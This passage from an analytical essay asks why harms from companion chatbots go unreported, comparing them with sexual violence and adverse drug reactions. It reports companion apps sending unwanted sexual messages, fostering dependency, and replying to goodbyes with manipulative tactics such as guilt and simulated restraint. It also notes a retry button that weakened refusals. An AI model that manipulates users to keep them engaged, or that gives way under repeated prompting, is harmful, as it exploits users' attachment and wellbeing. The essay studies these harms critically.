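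The planned transfer is real, but it is not a reprisal, and it will affect people whether or not they complained. Nobody has shown that the buyer will reveal any conversation to anyone. But the transfer does weaken one reason not to worry. A participant in Eom and colleagues' study assumed that most personal data would disappear into anonymised training sets that "nobody's ever going to see", whereas Character.AI's chats will stay attached to accounts so that users can return to them. Anyone considering reporting an intimate harm to a company, perhaps under their real name, has reason to ask who might own that company in a few years.

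### Losing the companion

Some users may keep quiet because they want to keep the companion that harmed them. Replika's history shows why they might fear losing it if they complain. In February 2023 an update abruptly removed the app's erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Boles (2026) recounts in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. Italy fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million in 2025, and the app is still banned there.

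Complaints of sexual harassment in Google Play reviews had peaked about two months before the update. The known trigger for the feature's removal is the Italian authority's concern about children, and nobody has shown that the reviews played a part. But users would have found it hard to tell whether the complaints had led to the removal, because people had complained about sexual messages, an authority had stepped in, and the sexual messages had stopped for everyone, including those who wanted them.

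OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o supports the fear less well. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Users found that the older model had gone. According to Eom and colleagues, OpenAI later retired GPT-4o altogether, citing product consolidation and better customisation. Criticism of sycophantic chatbots may have influenced the design of GPT-5, but there is no sign that reports of harm from companion users led to GPT-4o's retirement.

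The grief after both changes is well documented. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. Boles reported their results in September 2026:

- On the Replika forum, the share of posts with a negative tone rose from 13% to 38%.
- On the ChatGPT forums, where OpenAI had announced the change in advance, it rose from 20% to 33%.
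- Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on Replika's forum and 15% on ChatGPT's also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Earlier work by De Freitas and co-authors, which Eom and colleagues cite, also described grief, and distress that the companion no longer had the same identity. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed said the change of model felt like the companion "being ripped out of my arms". Another spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after an update to the companion app Kindroid, and was always wary of losing it again.

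The percentages are shares of posts, and unhappy users probably post more after an upsetting change, which would push the negative share up even if most other users didn't mind. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users may be heavier users than average and that words in a post are not a diagnosis. The study gives good evidence that some people suffer when a company changes their companion. It didn't test whether anyone had withheld a complaint to prevent such a change, and nobody else seems to have looked into it.

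The closest parallel in the crime data is the 21% of unreported domestic violence in which the victim was protecting the offender. Someone can want her partner to stop hitting her without wanting him arrested, just as a user may want the unwanted messages to stop without losing the companion. In both cases, the only remedy available may be more drastic than the person wants.

The parallel is weaker for the consequences of a single report. One call to the police can lead to a partner's arrest that night, whereas one complaint is very unlikely to make a company alter its chatbot. So a user who stays silent only to protect her own companion is probably overestimating the risk. But if a company or regulator acts, the loss can affect every user at once, as it did at Replika and again in China in 2026, when providers restricted or withdrew companions as new rules took effect. A user might therefore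 stay silent to protect others in her forum, or because she expects them to blame her.

How much a user has to lose also depends on how easily they can move their companion to another platform. Some of Eom and colleagues' interviewees said they would switch platforms after being harmed, especially if they could take their conversation history or the companion's specifications with them. But Chinese users who tried to rebuild lost companions from old records often found that the personality didn't come back, so moving a companion may work less well than the interviewees expect.

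A survey could show which of these fears stops people from reporting, provided it doesn't combine different reasons into one category, as the US crime data does. It should have separate answers for "I was afraid of what someone would do to me", "I didn't want to lose my chatbot or get it changed", fear of a ban, and fear that other people would see the chats. Researchers should also ask everyone who did report whether any of these things happened afterwards, and whether they think the report was the cause.

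## Judging whether those who receive reports are trusted

Someone who feels no shame and fears no reprisal may still think that reporting is a waste of time. She might expect the police or the company not to believe her, or to believe her but treat her badly, for example by asking what she did to cause it. Or she might expect a polite hearing and no result. Surveys often group these beliefs together as distrust, but kinder staff won't help if people stay away because complaints lead nowhere, and people who expect to be called liars will still stay away from a body that acts on complaints.

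*That Came Back to Haunt Me*, a study of what women who have survived violence think about police body cameras, lists similar worries: that officers will minimise the abuse, blame or shame the victim, or be unable or unwilling to act.

### What people expected when they stayed silent

Two surveys show how common some of these beliefs are. *Rape and sexual assault survivors' experience of the police* (Hohl, Pullerits and colleagues, 2024) collected reasons for not reporting from 345 people in England and Wales whose cases the police didn't know about. *Rape Victims' Perceptions of Quality of Encounters With the Swedish Police* (Rudolfsson, Hammond and Björklund, 2024) surveyed 106 women who had been raped, 32 of whom had not gone to the police. In both surveys, people could give several reasons.

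| Reason for not reporting | England and Wales (345 people) | Sweden (32 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the police would not believe them | 44% | No such option |
| Negative view of how police treat victims | No such option | 44% (14) |
| Earlier bad experience of the police | 16% | No such option |
| Expected no prosecution and sentence | No such option | 63% (20) |
| Low conviction rates or reputation | 34% | No such option |
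| Didn't see what good would come of it | 33% | No such option |
| Shame (in England and Wales, embarrassment or shame) | 57% | 41% (13) |
| Afraid that others would find out | No such option | 44% (14) |
| Afraid of the perpetrator | 26% | 31% (10) |
| Afraid of an accusation of defamation | No such option | 28% (9) |

In Sweden, the most common reason for not reporting was that it seemed futile. In England and Wales, that reason ranked well behind the fear of not being believed. The Swedish women couldn't choose that fear because it wasn't on their list, so the ranking depends partly on which reasons the researchers included.

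The 63% figure also depends on who answered. Rudolfsson and colleagues recruited through support organisations and posters in emergency gynaecology units, and a woman could take part only if she had reported the rape or sought medical care. The 32 women who did not report to the police had therefore all told a doctor or nurse something. Seventy per cent of the sample had reported to the police, compared with an estimated one in five rapes in Sweden. The invitation also used the word "rape", which may have put off women who wouldn't use that word for what happened to them. With only 32 women, the 95% interval around the 63% runs from about 46% to 79%, even if one treats them as a random sample.

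One Swedish result seems to count against distrust as a cause of silence, but the survey measured trust afterwards. Only 28% of the women had a high level of trust in police work, compared with 62% of Swedish women generally, but average trust did not differ significantly between those who had reported and those who hadn't. Some women may have trusted the police enough to report and then lost that trust. Among those who had dealt with officers, trust in police work was closely related to how well the meeting had gone (a correlation of 0.73). A better study would ask people what they expect before anything happens and then see who reports.

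### How many reports end in a conviction

People who expect nothing to come of a report are usually right, if "something" means a conviction. Attrition is the loss of reported cases at each later stage, from investigation to conviction. England and Wales have recent figures for each stage. The number of recorded rapes comes from official statistics that UnHerd (2026) reported in January. The other figures come from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides whether to charge suspects in the cases police send it. Its *Number of rape suspects charged reaches 20-year high, new data reveals* covers the year to March 2026.

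| Stage | Number in a year | Per 100 recorded rapes |
|---|---|---|
| Police record a rape | 74,265 | 100 |
| Police refer a case to prosecutors | more than 9,500 | 13 |
| Prosecutors charge a suspect | 5,628 | 8 |
| A court convicts | 2,900 | 4 |

Four in 100 is a rough figure. The table shows how many cases passed each point in about a year, and many of that year's convictions will be for offences the police recorded earlier. The police count offences and prosecutors count suspects, so a man accused of three rapes can appear three times in the top row and once in the others. Prosecutors also still count a case as rape if the conviction is for something else. Inspectors found that police forces correctly recorded 93% of rape offences in 2021–25, so some cases are missing even from the top row.

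The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) avoids some of these problems by following the offences recorded in a given year. Of rapes recorded in the year to March 2026, 3.4% had led to a charge by the time the figures came out. The final rate will be higher, because the median time to a rape charge was 438 days. For rapes recorded the previous year, the share charged rose from 2.8% at first publication to 5.2% a year later. By then police had closed 68.4% of those cases for "evidential difficulties", a category that includes cases where the victim no longer supports action.

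The CPS's 5,628 rape charges are equal to about 59% of the 9,500 cases police referred to it. It advertises that it charges nearly four in five of the cases police refer, but this is true only of cases in which it made a decision. Most recorded rapes never reach the CPS.

Cases continue to drop out after a suspect is charged. According to the CPS, 8.4% of rape prosecutions completed in January to March 2026 stopped because the victim no longer supported the case or was unable to, and 59.0% ended in a conviction. For adult rape, there were 2,100 new prosecutions and only 822 finished, so the queue is growing.

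A count of chatbot harms depends on the stage of the reporting process it comes from. If a company published only the complaints it had upheld, the total could understate the number of harms as much as convictions understate the number of rapes.

### What people want from a report

A low conviction rate would deter fewer people from reporting if they wanted something other than a conviction. When Hohl and colleagues asked people whose cases had come to police attention what a good outcome would be, 88% said it was extremely important to stop the perpetrator from doing it again. A conviction ranked last of seven outcomes, with 56% calling it extremely important. The women in the Swedish study also rated being believed and supported above a conviction.

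Results still mattered to the Swedish women. Whether a case went to court accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much justice they felt they had received, compared with about 11% for the quality of their meetings with the police. People may underrate the importance of a trial until they find out whether their case will get one.

Chatbot users will often want something more modest, such as an end to the sexual messages or the return of a companion's old personality. When they say "nothing will come of it," they mean that the company won't fix its product. The company could prove them wrong by fixing it, which could take much less time than a court case.

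### What a bad response does to later reports

McQueen, Murphy-Oikonen and colleagues (2021), in *Sexual assault*, interviewed 23 women in northwestern Ontario who had reported a sexual assault and felt that the police did not believe them. Several did not call the police about later violence. One never called when a partner hit her, because she thought they wouldn't believe her. Another, whose partner beat her badly, waited two years to call. The interviews show that disbelief can deter later reports, but not how often, because the researchers excluded women whose cases had led to charges.

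Hohl and colleagues asked 2,858 people with experience of the police whether they would report a sexual offence again, and only about four in ten said they were likely to. (The published report at first gave this as one in ten, and the wrong figure may still be in circulation.) The answers varied with how many of four actions officers had taken: referring the person to a support service, explaining victims' rights, doing something to protect the person from the suspect, and looking at all the evidence. Among people who had received none of these, 17% would report again, compared with 90% of those who had received all four.

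We shouldn't attribute the whole 73-point gap to the four actions. Officers may do more in strong cases, which also tend to end better, and someone who is pleased with the result may remember the police more kindly. The respondents were volunteers, and saying you would report again is easier than doing it. But an effect a quarter that size would still matter a good deal, and none of the four actions requires a conviction.

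Bad treatment also leads people to abandon cases that are already open. Of 244 people who had withdrawn from an investigation or prosecution, 31% said the way officers treated them was a reason, and 20% said the police had pressed them to drop the case.

Some improvements look easy to make. In the Swedish study, women whose interviewer explained the reasons for the questions tended to find them less intrusive and less blaming, though the correlations were modest (around 0.3). Only 23 women said they had received an explanation. A chatbot company that asks for a transcript of a sexual conversation could explain why it needs the transcript and who will read it.

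### Why a US study found the opposite

Rodríguez and colleagues' study of women who sought emergency care after an assault found much more positive results. Of 628 women, 470 (75%) were interested in speaking to the police. Among those who spoke to them, 86% were satisfied with how the officer treated them and 90% felt the officer believed them. In England and Wales, only 41% of Hohl and colleagues' respondents felt believed.

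American police may be better at this, but how the US study recruited women could explain much of the difference. Every woman in it had already let a nurse collect evidence, and someone who expects nothing from the police has less reason to have that examination. The study also excluded women who planned to keep living with the attacker, and Hohl and colleagues found that people assaulted by a partner had the worst experiences with the police.

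Most eligible women didn't take part either. Staff approached 2,842 and enrolled 706. If none of the others had wanted to speak to the police, the share who were interested would have been about 17%. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows how much the 75% depends on who agreed to join.

Hohl and colleagues' sample, by contrast, leans towards people with a grievance, because anyone could answer, even years after the event, and those people had an obvious motive to do so. But about half of the respondents came through police publicity, so people who avoid everything to do with the police may be missing from this survey too.

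The timing of the surveys also matters. The American women typically spoke to an officer one day after the assault and described the meeting six weeks later, before most investigations could have failed. In England and Wales, 73% of respondents' cases had closed. Respondents who had been in contact with the police in the past three months were more positive, and 60% of them thought the police were doing a good job. Both surveys are compatible with a good first meeting followed by a long period of disappointment.

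So the 75% is good evidence against the idea that victims generally want nothing to do with the police. But it is not a reporting rate, and the reporting rates for rape and sexual assault in the US crime survey are much lower.

The American study also shows that willingness isn't enough, since at least 50 women who were interested never spoke to the police. Women with low incomes, less education or Latina ethnicity were less likely to have spoken to them, although they were no less interested. Something other than reluctance must have got in their way, but the study doesn't show what.

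### What companies do with complaints

Chatbot users usually complain to the company that made the chatbot, which has an obvious stake in the outcome. A few interviewees in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* had tried this or seen others try.

The most detailed account comes from the user who said that developers deleted negative posts and blocked people. The user said that when people described a problem in the forum, the lead developer would reply that they "must have said it somewhere" or ask whether they were sure they hadn't wanted it. Technical faults had also kept this user from posting in some reporting channels. Another participant got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the participant had probably tried to jailbreak the chatbot (trick it into breaking its own rules). A third left Nomi because the development team became confrontational with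 people who raised legitimate problems on Discord.

The formal complaint to OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act had gone unanswered for over a month at the time of the interview. It concerned the company's safety system rather than anything a companion had done, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles reports of harm. The company may also have replied after the interview.

These accounts include disbelief, blame and silence, the three things people fear from the police. But they are one-sided, and a developer might describe the same exchanges quite differently. Eom and colleagues chose to treat what participants said about their own lives as authoritative, without requiring outside verification. Posts can also go missing for mundane reasons, such as the advertising filter blamed for some missing posts on the Replika forum. Because chatbots respond to what people type, asking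 about prompts can be ordinary troubleshooting.

Asking users what they typed can still sound like an accusation. One of the Canadian women remembered a police officer asking what she had been wearing, and a user who has just described an unwanted sexual message may hear the company's question in the same way. The company could often avoid the question by first asking permission to read the conversation.

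A published complaints procedure doesn't show whether the company follows it. To test that, researchers could recruit users who are about to complain and have them record when a reply came, whether a person wrote it, whether it blamed them and whether anything changed. Some of these users should be complaining about billing, because a company that answers billing complaints within two days but ignores complaints about sexual messages has a different problem from one that ignores all complaints. Even a small test would be informative. If 20 of 50 complaints about sexual messages got no reply within a month, the share ignored would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 54%.

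### Whether anyone else would take the complaint

**Police.** If someone breaks into an account and publishes the chats, the police have a suspect to look for. If the chatbot itself produced the unwanted message, there may be no human sender, and an officer may not see a crime to record. The categories that police in England and Wales use to close a case mostly cover what happened to a suspect or why no action against one was possible, though one covers action by another body. If the police turn a user away because they see no crime, she may well conclude that they didn't believe her.

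**Regulators.** Eom and colleagues point out that companion apps affect mental health without being medical devices and can foster dependency without falling under social media rules. They are consumer subscriptions, but ordinary product rules suit them poorly. Regulators often treat them as "general wellness apps", which are presumed to be low-risk and receive little oversight.

Some regulators have still acted, including Italy's data protection authority over Replika and state attorneys general over the sale of Character.AI's chats. In both cases, part of the problem fell within the authority's existing powers. An individual user would have to know which part of her experience to emphasise. A leak is plainly a privacy matter, but someone grieving for a companion after an update may find that no office treats this as its job.

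**Clinicians.** A doctor or therapist would probably recognise the distress and could treat it, but would have no power over the product. Even if the patient mentions the chatbot, a clinician who sees the attachment as a symptom of loneliness could record only the loneliness. Anyone looking for chatbot harms would then miss the case.

### Distrust or not knowing where to go

People who know where to report may still not do it. *Unwanted experiences and support among men and trans individuals*, a study of people working in Bangkok's sex industry, asked 100 participants where they would report an unwanted event. Only 14% didn't know, and 72% named the local police. But only 20% would contact the police if a customer sexually assaulted them, compared with 63% if a customer physically abused them and 58% if a customer robbed them. Telling these people where to report would therefore do little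 good. The figures can't show whether they expected disbelief, bad treatment or no result, or were ashamed.

The police are an obvious place to report rape, but a chatbot user may have no idea which authority, if any, deals with companion apps. Even some rape victims in the studies that Wieberneit and colleagues reviewed didn't know how or where to report.

Researchers can separate distrust from not knowing where to complain by first asking, "Do you know of any organisation that would take a complaint about this?" They should then ask people who name one how likely they think the organisation is to believe them, treat them with respect and do something about the problem. They should also check whether the organisation named takes such complaints. Someone who answers "no" may be well informed if no such organisation exists where she lives.

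Telling people where to report and earning their trust are different remedies, and their effects multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people suffer a harm, 30% know where to report it, and 10% of those who know do so. That gives 30 reports. If everyone knew where to report and trust stayed the same, there would be 100. If greater trust doubled the reporting rate among those who know, but no one else learned where to report, there would be 60. Doing both would give 200.

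In this example, publicity helps more than trust, but only if the people it reaches are as willing to report as those who already knew about the body receiving reports. Some of them will be making their first complaint about a chatbot. If the body blames them or doesn't reply, they may not try again, so a body that can't yet answer the complaints it gets should fix that before it advertises for more.

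## Checking where the comparison fails because the product did the harm

So far, the comparison with sexual violence has mostly concerned the person deciding whether to report. It fits less well when we consider who or what did the harm. A court can convict a rapist, but nobody can punish a chatbot, and nobody has established that one intends anything.

Some obstacles to reporting therefore disappear, because a chatbot can't take revenge and a user who complains won't send someone she loves to prison. But to complain, she has to see that somebody is responsible, and Namvarpour and colleagues note that harassment by AI challenges the usual ideas of perpetrator and victim. Some users blame their companion's mood or themselves for the harm.

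Others trace the problem to the company. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* had noticed that repeatedly pressing the retry button weakened a chatbot's refusals. It would decline four times, comply on the fifth attempt and then refuse less and less. This person found it hard to believe that the developers didn't know. That is an inference, but the company could check how the retry button affects refusals and fix it. From accounts like this, Eom and colleagues conclude that companies control the system, but responsibility falls on the users most invested in it, who bear the consequences when it changes or fails.

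### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed one of the first US lawsuits to test who is legally responsible for harm from a companion chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of using Character.AI. The court's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) sets out her allegations that Setzer became addicted to the app within a couple of months and exchanged sexual messages with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and that his parents took him to a therapist who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. If that is right, the therapist saw Setzer while the harm was going on and attributed it to the wrong product.

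Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her claims included wrongful death, product liability, unfair trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product.

Whether a chatbot counts as a product matters because strict product liability suits harms that nobody intended. The claimant has to show that a defective design caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove intent.

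In May 2025 Judge Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that Character.AI is a product insofar as the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She dismissed the claims of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which, as Futurism points out, are hard to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

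Google also remained in the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the court relied on concerns Google employees had allegedly raised in 2021, before the founders left to start Character AI. At that stage, the court couldn't consider evidence of what Google had since done about those concerns.

It will sometimes be hard to tell a design defect from expression. The easy cases include a missing age check, which is part of the design, and a character's opinion about politics, which is expression. A sexual message to a child is made of words, but Judge Conway reasoned in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. The company sought permission for an immediate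 appeal, and the free-speech group FIRE calls the ruling's treatment of the First Amendment cursory.

The case never went to trial. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reported that the terms were not immediately available. Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*, said the defendants also settled four other families' cases.

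So no court decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death. In the 2025 ruling, the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true because it was deciding only whether they could support a claim. The ruling gave later claimants a way to get their cases heard, but it didn't establish that they would win. A related argument succeeded in March 2026, when Californian jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That case was about social media, not chatbot characters that tell users they love them.

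Given the ruling, a complaint about harm will probably be more useful if it describes what the product did and which safeguards it lacked than if it tries to show that the chatbot was cruel.

### The company holds the transcript

Many rape cases depend on one person's word against another's. A conversation with a chatbot normally leaves a complete written record, which is better evidence than most victims of violence have. Nobody has to rely on memory to establish what the chatbot said.

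But the company holds the record. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her September 2025 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia said her lawyers had reviewed the messages her son wrote in the minutes before his death, but she had not been allowed to see them because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets. She was suing the company at the time, and it may have described the dispute differently. Still, if a parent with a lawyer, a federal lawsuit and a Senate hearing had not managed to read her child's last messages, an ordinary complainant would probably find it harder to get such records.

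Living users can usually open the app and copy the conversation, but they may not think of it in time. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues spent two or three weeks trying to stop a companion's unwanted sexual behaviour and then deleted the companion. Deleting it was a sensible way to end the problem, but it could also remove the user's copy of the evidence. Screenshots are also easy to edit, so a company that doubts a complaint can dismiss it unless someone checks the screenshot against the company's own log.

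Even an authentic log of a chatbot encouraging someone to stay up all night doesn't show whether that person would have slept otherwise. In a rape case the act is itself the harm, but when a user becomes dependent on a chatbot or self-harms, somebody still has to judge how the chatbot's messages affected the user, who may have been unwell before the first one.

### One fault can reach thousands of people

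A violent man may assault several people, but a fault in a popular chatbot can affect thousands at once. If n people suffer the same harm and each has a probability p of reporting it, then

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a man assaults three people and each has a 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that at least one will is 27%. Now suppose a chatbot fault affects 5,000 users, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting it. Each user is a hundred times less likely to report, but the chance of at least one report is 99.3%.

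Low reporting matters less for finding a fault than for counting its victims. In this invented example, the 5,000 users would send five reports on average, which could be enough to identify the problem but would be far too few to estimate its size.

The formula assumes that people decide independently. If they all stay silent for the same reason, such as a belief that complaints lead companies to remove companions, there may be no reports however many people the fault affects. The formula also assumes that one report is enough. If the company investigates only after five similar complaints, the chance of an investigation falls to about 56%. Someone also has to notice that the complaints are similar, which is difficult when each user's companion has a different name and personality.

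Still, one complainant's credibility matters much less than it does in a rape case. The 800 Replika reviews that complained of sexual harassment were about one product, and many described the same behaviour. Hundreds of strangers are unlikely to have invented the same story, even if a sceptic could doubt any one of them.

A tester can also try to reproduce the problem. Researchers have put companion apps through 200 test conversations to see how they behave, which nobody can do with a man accused of abuse.

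### What companions reply when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, with the language model GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers saved the reply. They used new accounts or fresh chats so that earlier conversations couldn't influence the result. Two of them judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they analysed only the replies on which both agreed.

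| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% comes from the first five apps, where 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The abstract gives it alongside the total of 1,200 goodbyes, which includes Flourish. Across all 1,200, the share is 31%.

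Both figures are shares of goodbyes, and most conversations don't contain one. In three other sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, and longer ones were more likely to. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. A daily user could still get such a reply a couple of times a month.

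An audit in which software talks to software can't show how people react, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then picked one of three goodbyes. Jessie gave a reply chosen at random from six, and the participants could leave or keep talking. In another study, 1,137 adults read a single exchange from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how likely they were to criticise the app to others.

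| Tactic | Reply in the experiments | Share of the 374 manipulative replies | Average messages after the goodbye | Intention to criticise the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 36 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 67 |
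| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 62 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

People were least inclined to complain about the tactic that kept them in the chat longest, in which the chatbot promised it had one more thing to say. Participants stayed for an average of 98 seconds after that message, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye, and it worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People who read it rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply but were no more likely to criticise the app. A count of complaints would therefore include the grabbing and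 pleading but miss the most effective tactic.

The ratings measure intentions, and they come from people with no attachment to the fictional companion. A long-term user might forgive "I exist solely for you" or find it touching. If so, complaints from real users would understate the emotional tactics as well.

**A controlling partner or a sales technique?** After the first experiment, one participant posted about Jessie's reply on Reddit, and others joined in, calling the chatbot possessive and clingy. One commenter was reminded of a girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left, and of another who had hit them. Many participants also behaved as though they owed Jessie an explanation. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued past a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user was polite about it. One user offered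 to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

But a controlling partner's words work because of what may happen if the other person leaves. Jessie could do nothing to someone who closed the window, and there is no sign that participants were afraid. Curiosity and anger explained why they kept writing, while guilt and enjoyment did not. They had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether guilt would keep someone from leaving a companion they had talked to for two years.

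De Freitas and colleagues classify the replies as a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people against their own interests, usually for the company's benefit. This fits the business model of companion apps, which earn more from subscriptions, purchases and advertising when people use them longer. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, offered no paid extras at the time and produced no manipulative replies.

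Calling these replies a sales technique implies that somebody chose them, but the researchers don't know how they arise. They could come from the developers' instructions, from optimisation for longer chats or from an unplanned effect of training. The companies behind the five commercial apps all have a profit motive to keep users chatting, yet the rates of these replies range from 13.5% to 59%, so that motive can't be the whole explanation. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users who wanted a jealous lover may have written some of them.

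The replies therefore sound like a controlling partner's, and they benefit the company whether or not it planned them. Anyone investigating a complaint can set aside the chatbot's motives and ask the company whether it knew about the replies, measured their effect on use and could have removed them.

### Users can leave, but leaving doesn't produce a report

Leaving a violent partner may put someone in danger, whereas a chatbot user can delete the app in seconds and be physically safe. This is probably the largest difference between the two situations, but it doesn't make reports more likely.

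Users who leave may see no point in complaining because they have solved their own problem. Those who stay often have a reason not to complain. The people Eom and colleagues interviewed had generally stayed despite recognising harms. One, who was emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, said "I am not blind" and kept using it. Another wanted researchers to treat addiction as a main harm in its own right, and expected catastrophic emotional consequences for many people if a platform shut down. Because the study recruited from companion communities, it shows how people explain staying but not how many leave.

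Deleting the app also doesn't help the next user. If the people who mind a fault most are the first to leave, those who remain will mind it less, and complaints could fall while the fault stays the same. A company that looked only at the number of complaints might think it had fixed the problem.

### The rival comparison: drug side effects

Patients who stop taking a medicine because it made them ill are in a similar position. An adverse-event report is a notice to a regulator or maker that a drug, device or other product may have caused harm. Adverse-event reporting is the obvious alternative to sexual violence as a comparison because, as with companion chatbots, a product did the harm, one fault can affect many people, and nobody needs to prove intent.

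Adverse drug reactions also go unreported on a large scale. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study made it possible to compare the reactions researchers found by looking intensively with those that had reached an official reporting system, much like comparing a victimisation survey with police records. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported.

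The 94% is the median of estimates from very different studies, not the share of all drug reactions that go unreported. A quarter of the estimates were below 82% and a quarter were above 98%. Each report would represent between five and six reactions at 82%, and 50 at 98%. Multiplying chatbot complaints by a drug figure would have the same problem as multiplying them by a figure for sexual violence.

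Even serious drug reactions usually go unreported. Five studies of general practice found that 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of cases reached the national reporting programme. But low reporting rates are not inevitable. The paper also cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

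Newer research has not produced a better overall figure. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, which covers 2012 to 2021, calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and uses an estimate from 2006. Many of the reports that are filed are incomplete. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports in the American and Canadian databases contained 30% of the information it looked for, compared with 40% in the British database and 51% in the Danish one.

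### Why drug reactions go unreported

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. The reasons were mostly dull:

- Not knowing what to report, or how, came up in 86% of the studies.
- Lack of time, interest or effort came up in 85%.
- Believing that drugs on the market are already known to be safe came up in 46%.
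- Lack of confidence, including a fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion, came up in 45%.
- Fear of a lawsuit came up in 29%.

These are shares of studies. The shares of respondents are lower, averaging 38% for the first reason and 27% for the fourth.

Patients are a closer match for chatbot users than doctors and nurses, who describe something that happened to somebody else. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 relevant studies. Ignorance was again the most common reason for not reporting, appearing in ten of them. Trust in approved drugs and lack of effort each appeared in six. Some patients didn't report because the reaction had passed or because they had stopped taking the medicine, which is equivalent to deleting a chatbot app. Others thought reporting was a doctor's job,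 or had heard nothing back about an earlier report.

The review does not list shame among its reasons, but it might have if Costa and colleagues had not left out studies of particular illnesses and treatments. Patients taking a drug for impotence or addiction may well feel embarrassed about a side effect. The reviewers also started with a researcher's list from the 1970s of reasons professionals don't report, which may not have had a category for a patient's shame.

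Even so, the drug evidence shows that most harms can go unreported where people feel little shame. Learning that 95% of chatbot harms went unreported would not establish stigma as the cause, because ignorance and inconvenience alone can produce a figure that high. Stigma could still matter, since a user can be both ashamed and unaware that anyone takes complaints.

The comparison with drugs also has weak points. Patients seldom love a pill the way users may love a chatbot, and they can describe a rash without handing over intimate conversations. A doctor or pharmacist may also notice a reaction to a prescribed medicine and report it, but a companion app has no such intermediary. Unlike a pill's ingredients, a chatbot's answers depend on the conversation and may change with the next update, so a report without a date and a model version could be almost impossible to check.

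It is also doubtful whether existing reporting systems could simply take on chatbots. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) covers AI products that US regulators have authorised as medical devices, and says it is unclear how well the official database of device problems captures those specific to AI. Companion apps usually fall outside that system.

### When a person is also responsible

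In some cases there is a human perpetrator, and most of the differences described above shrink or disappear.

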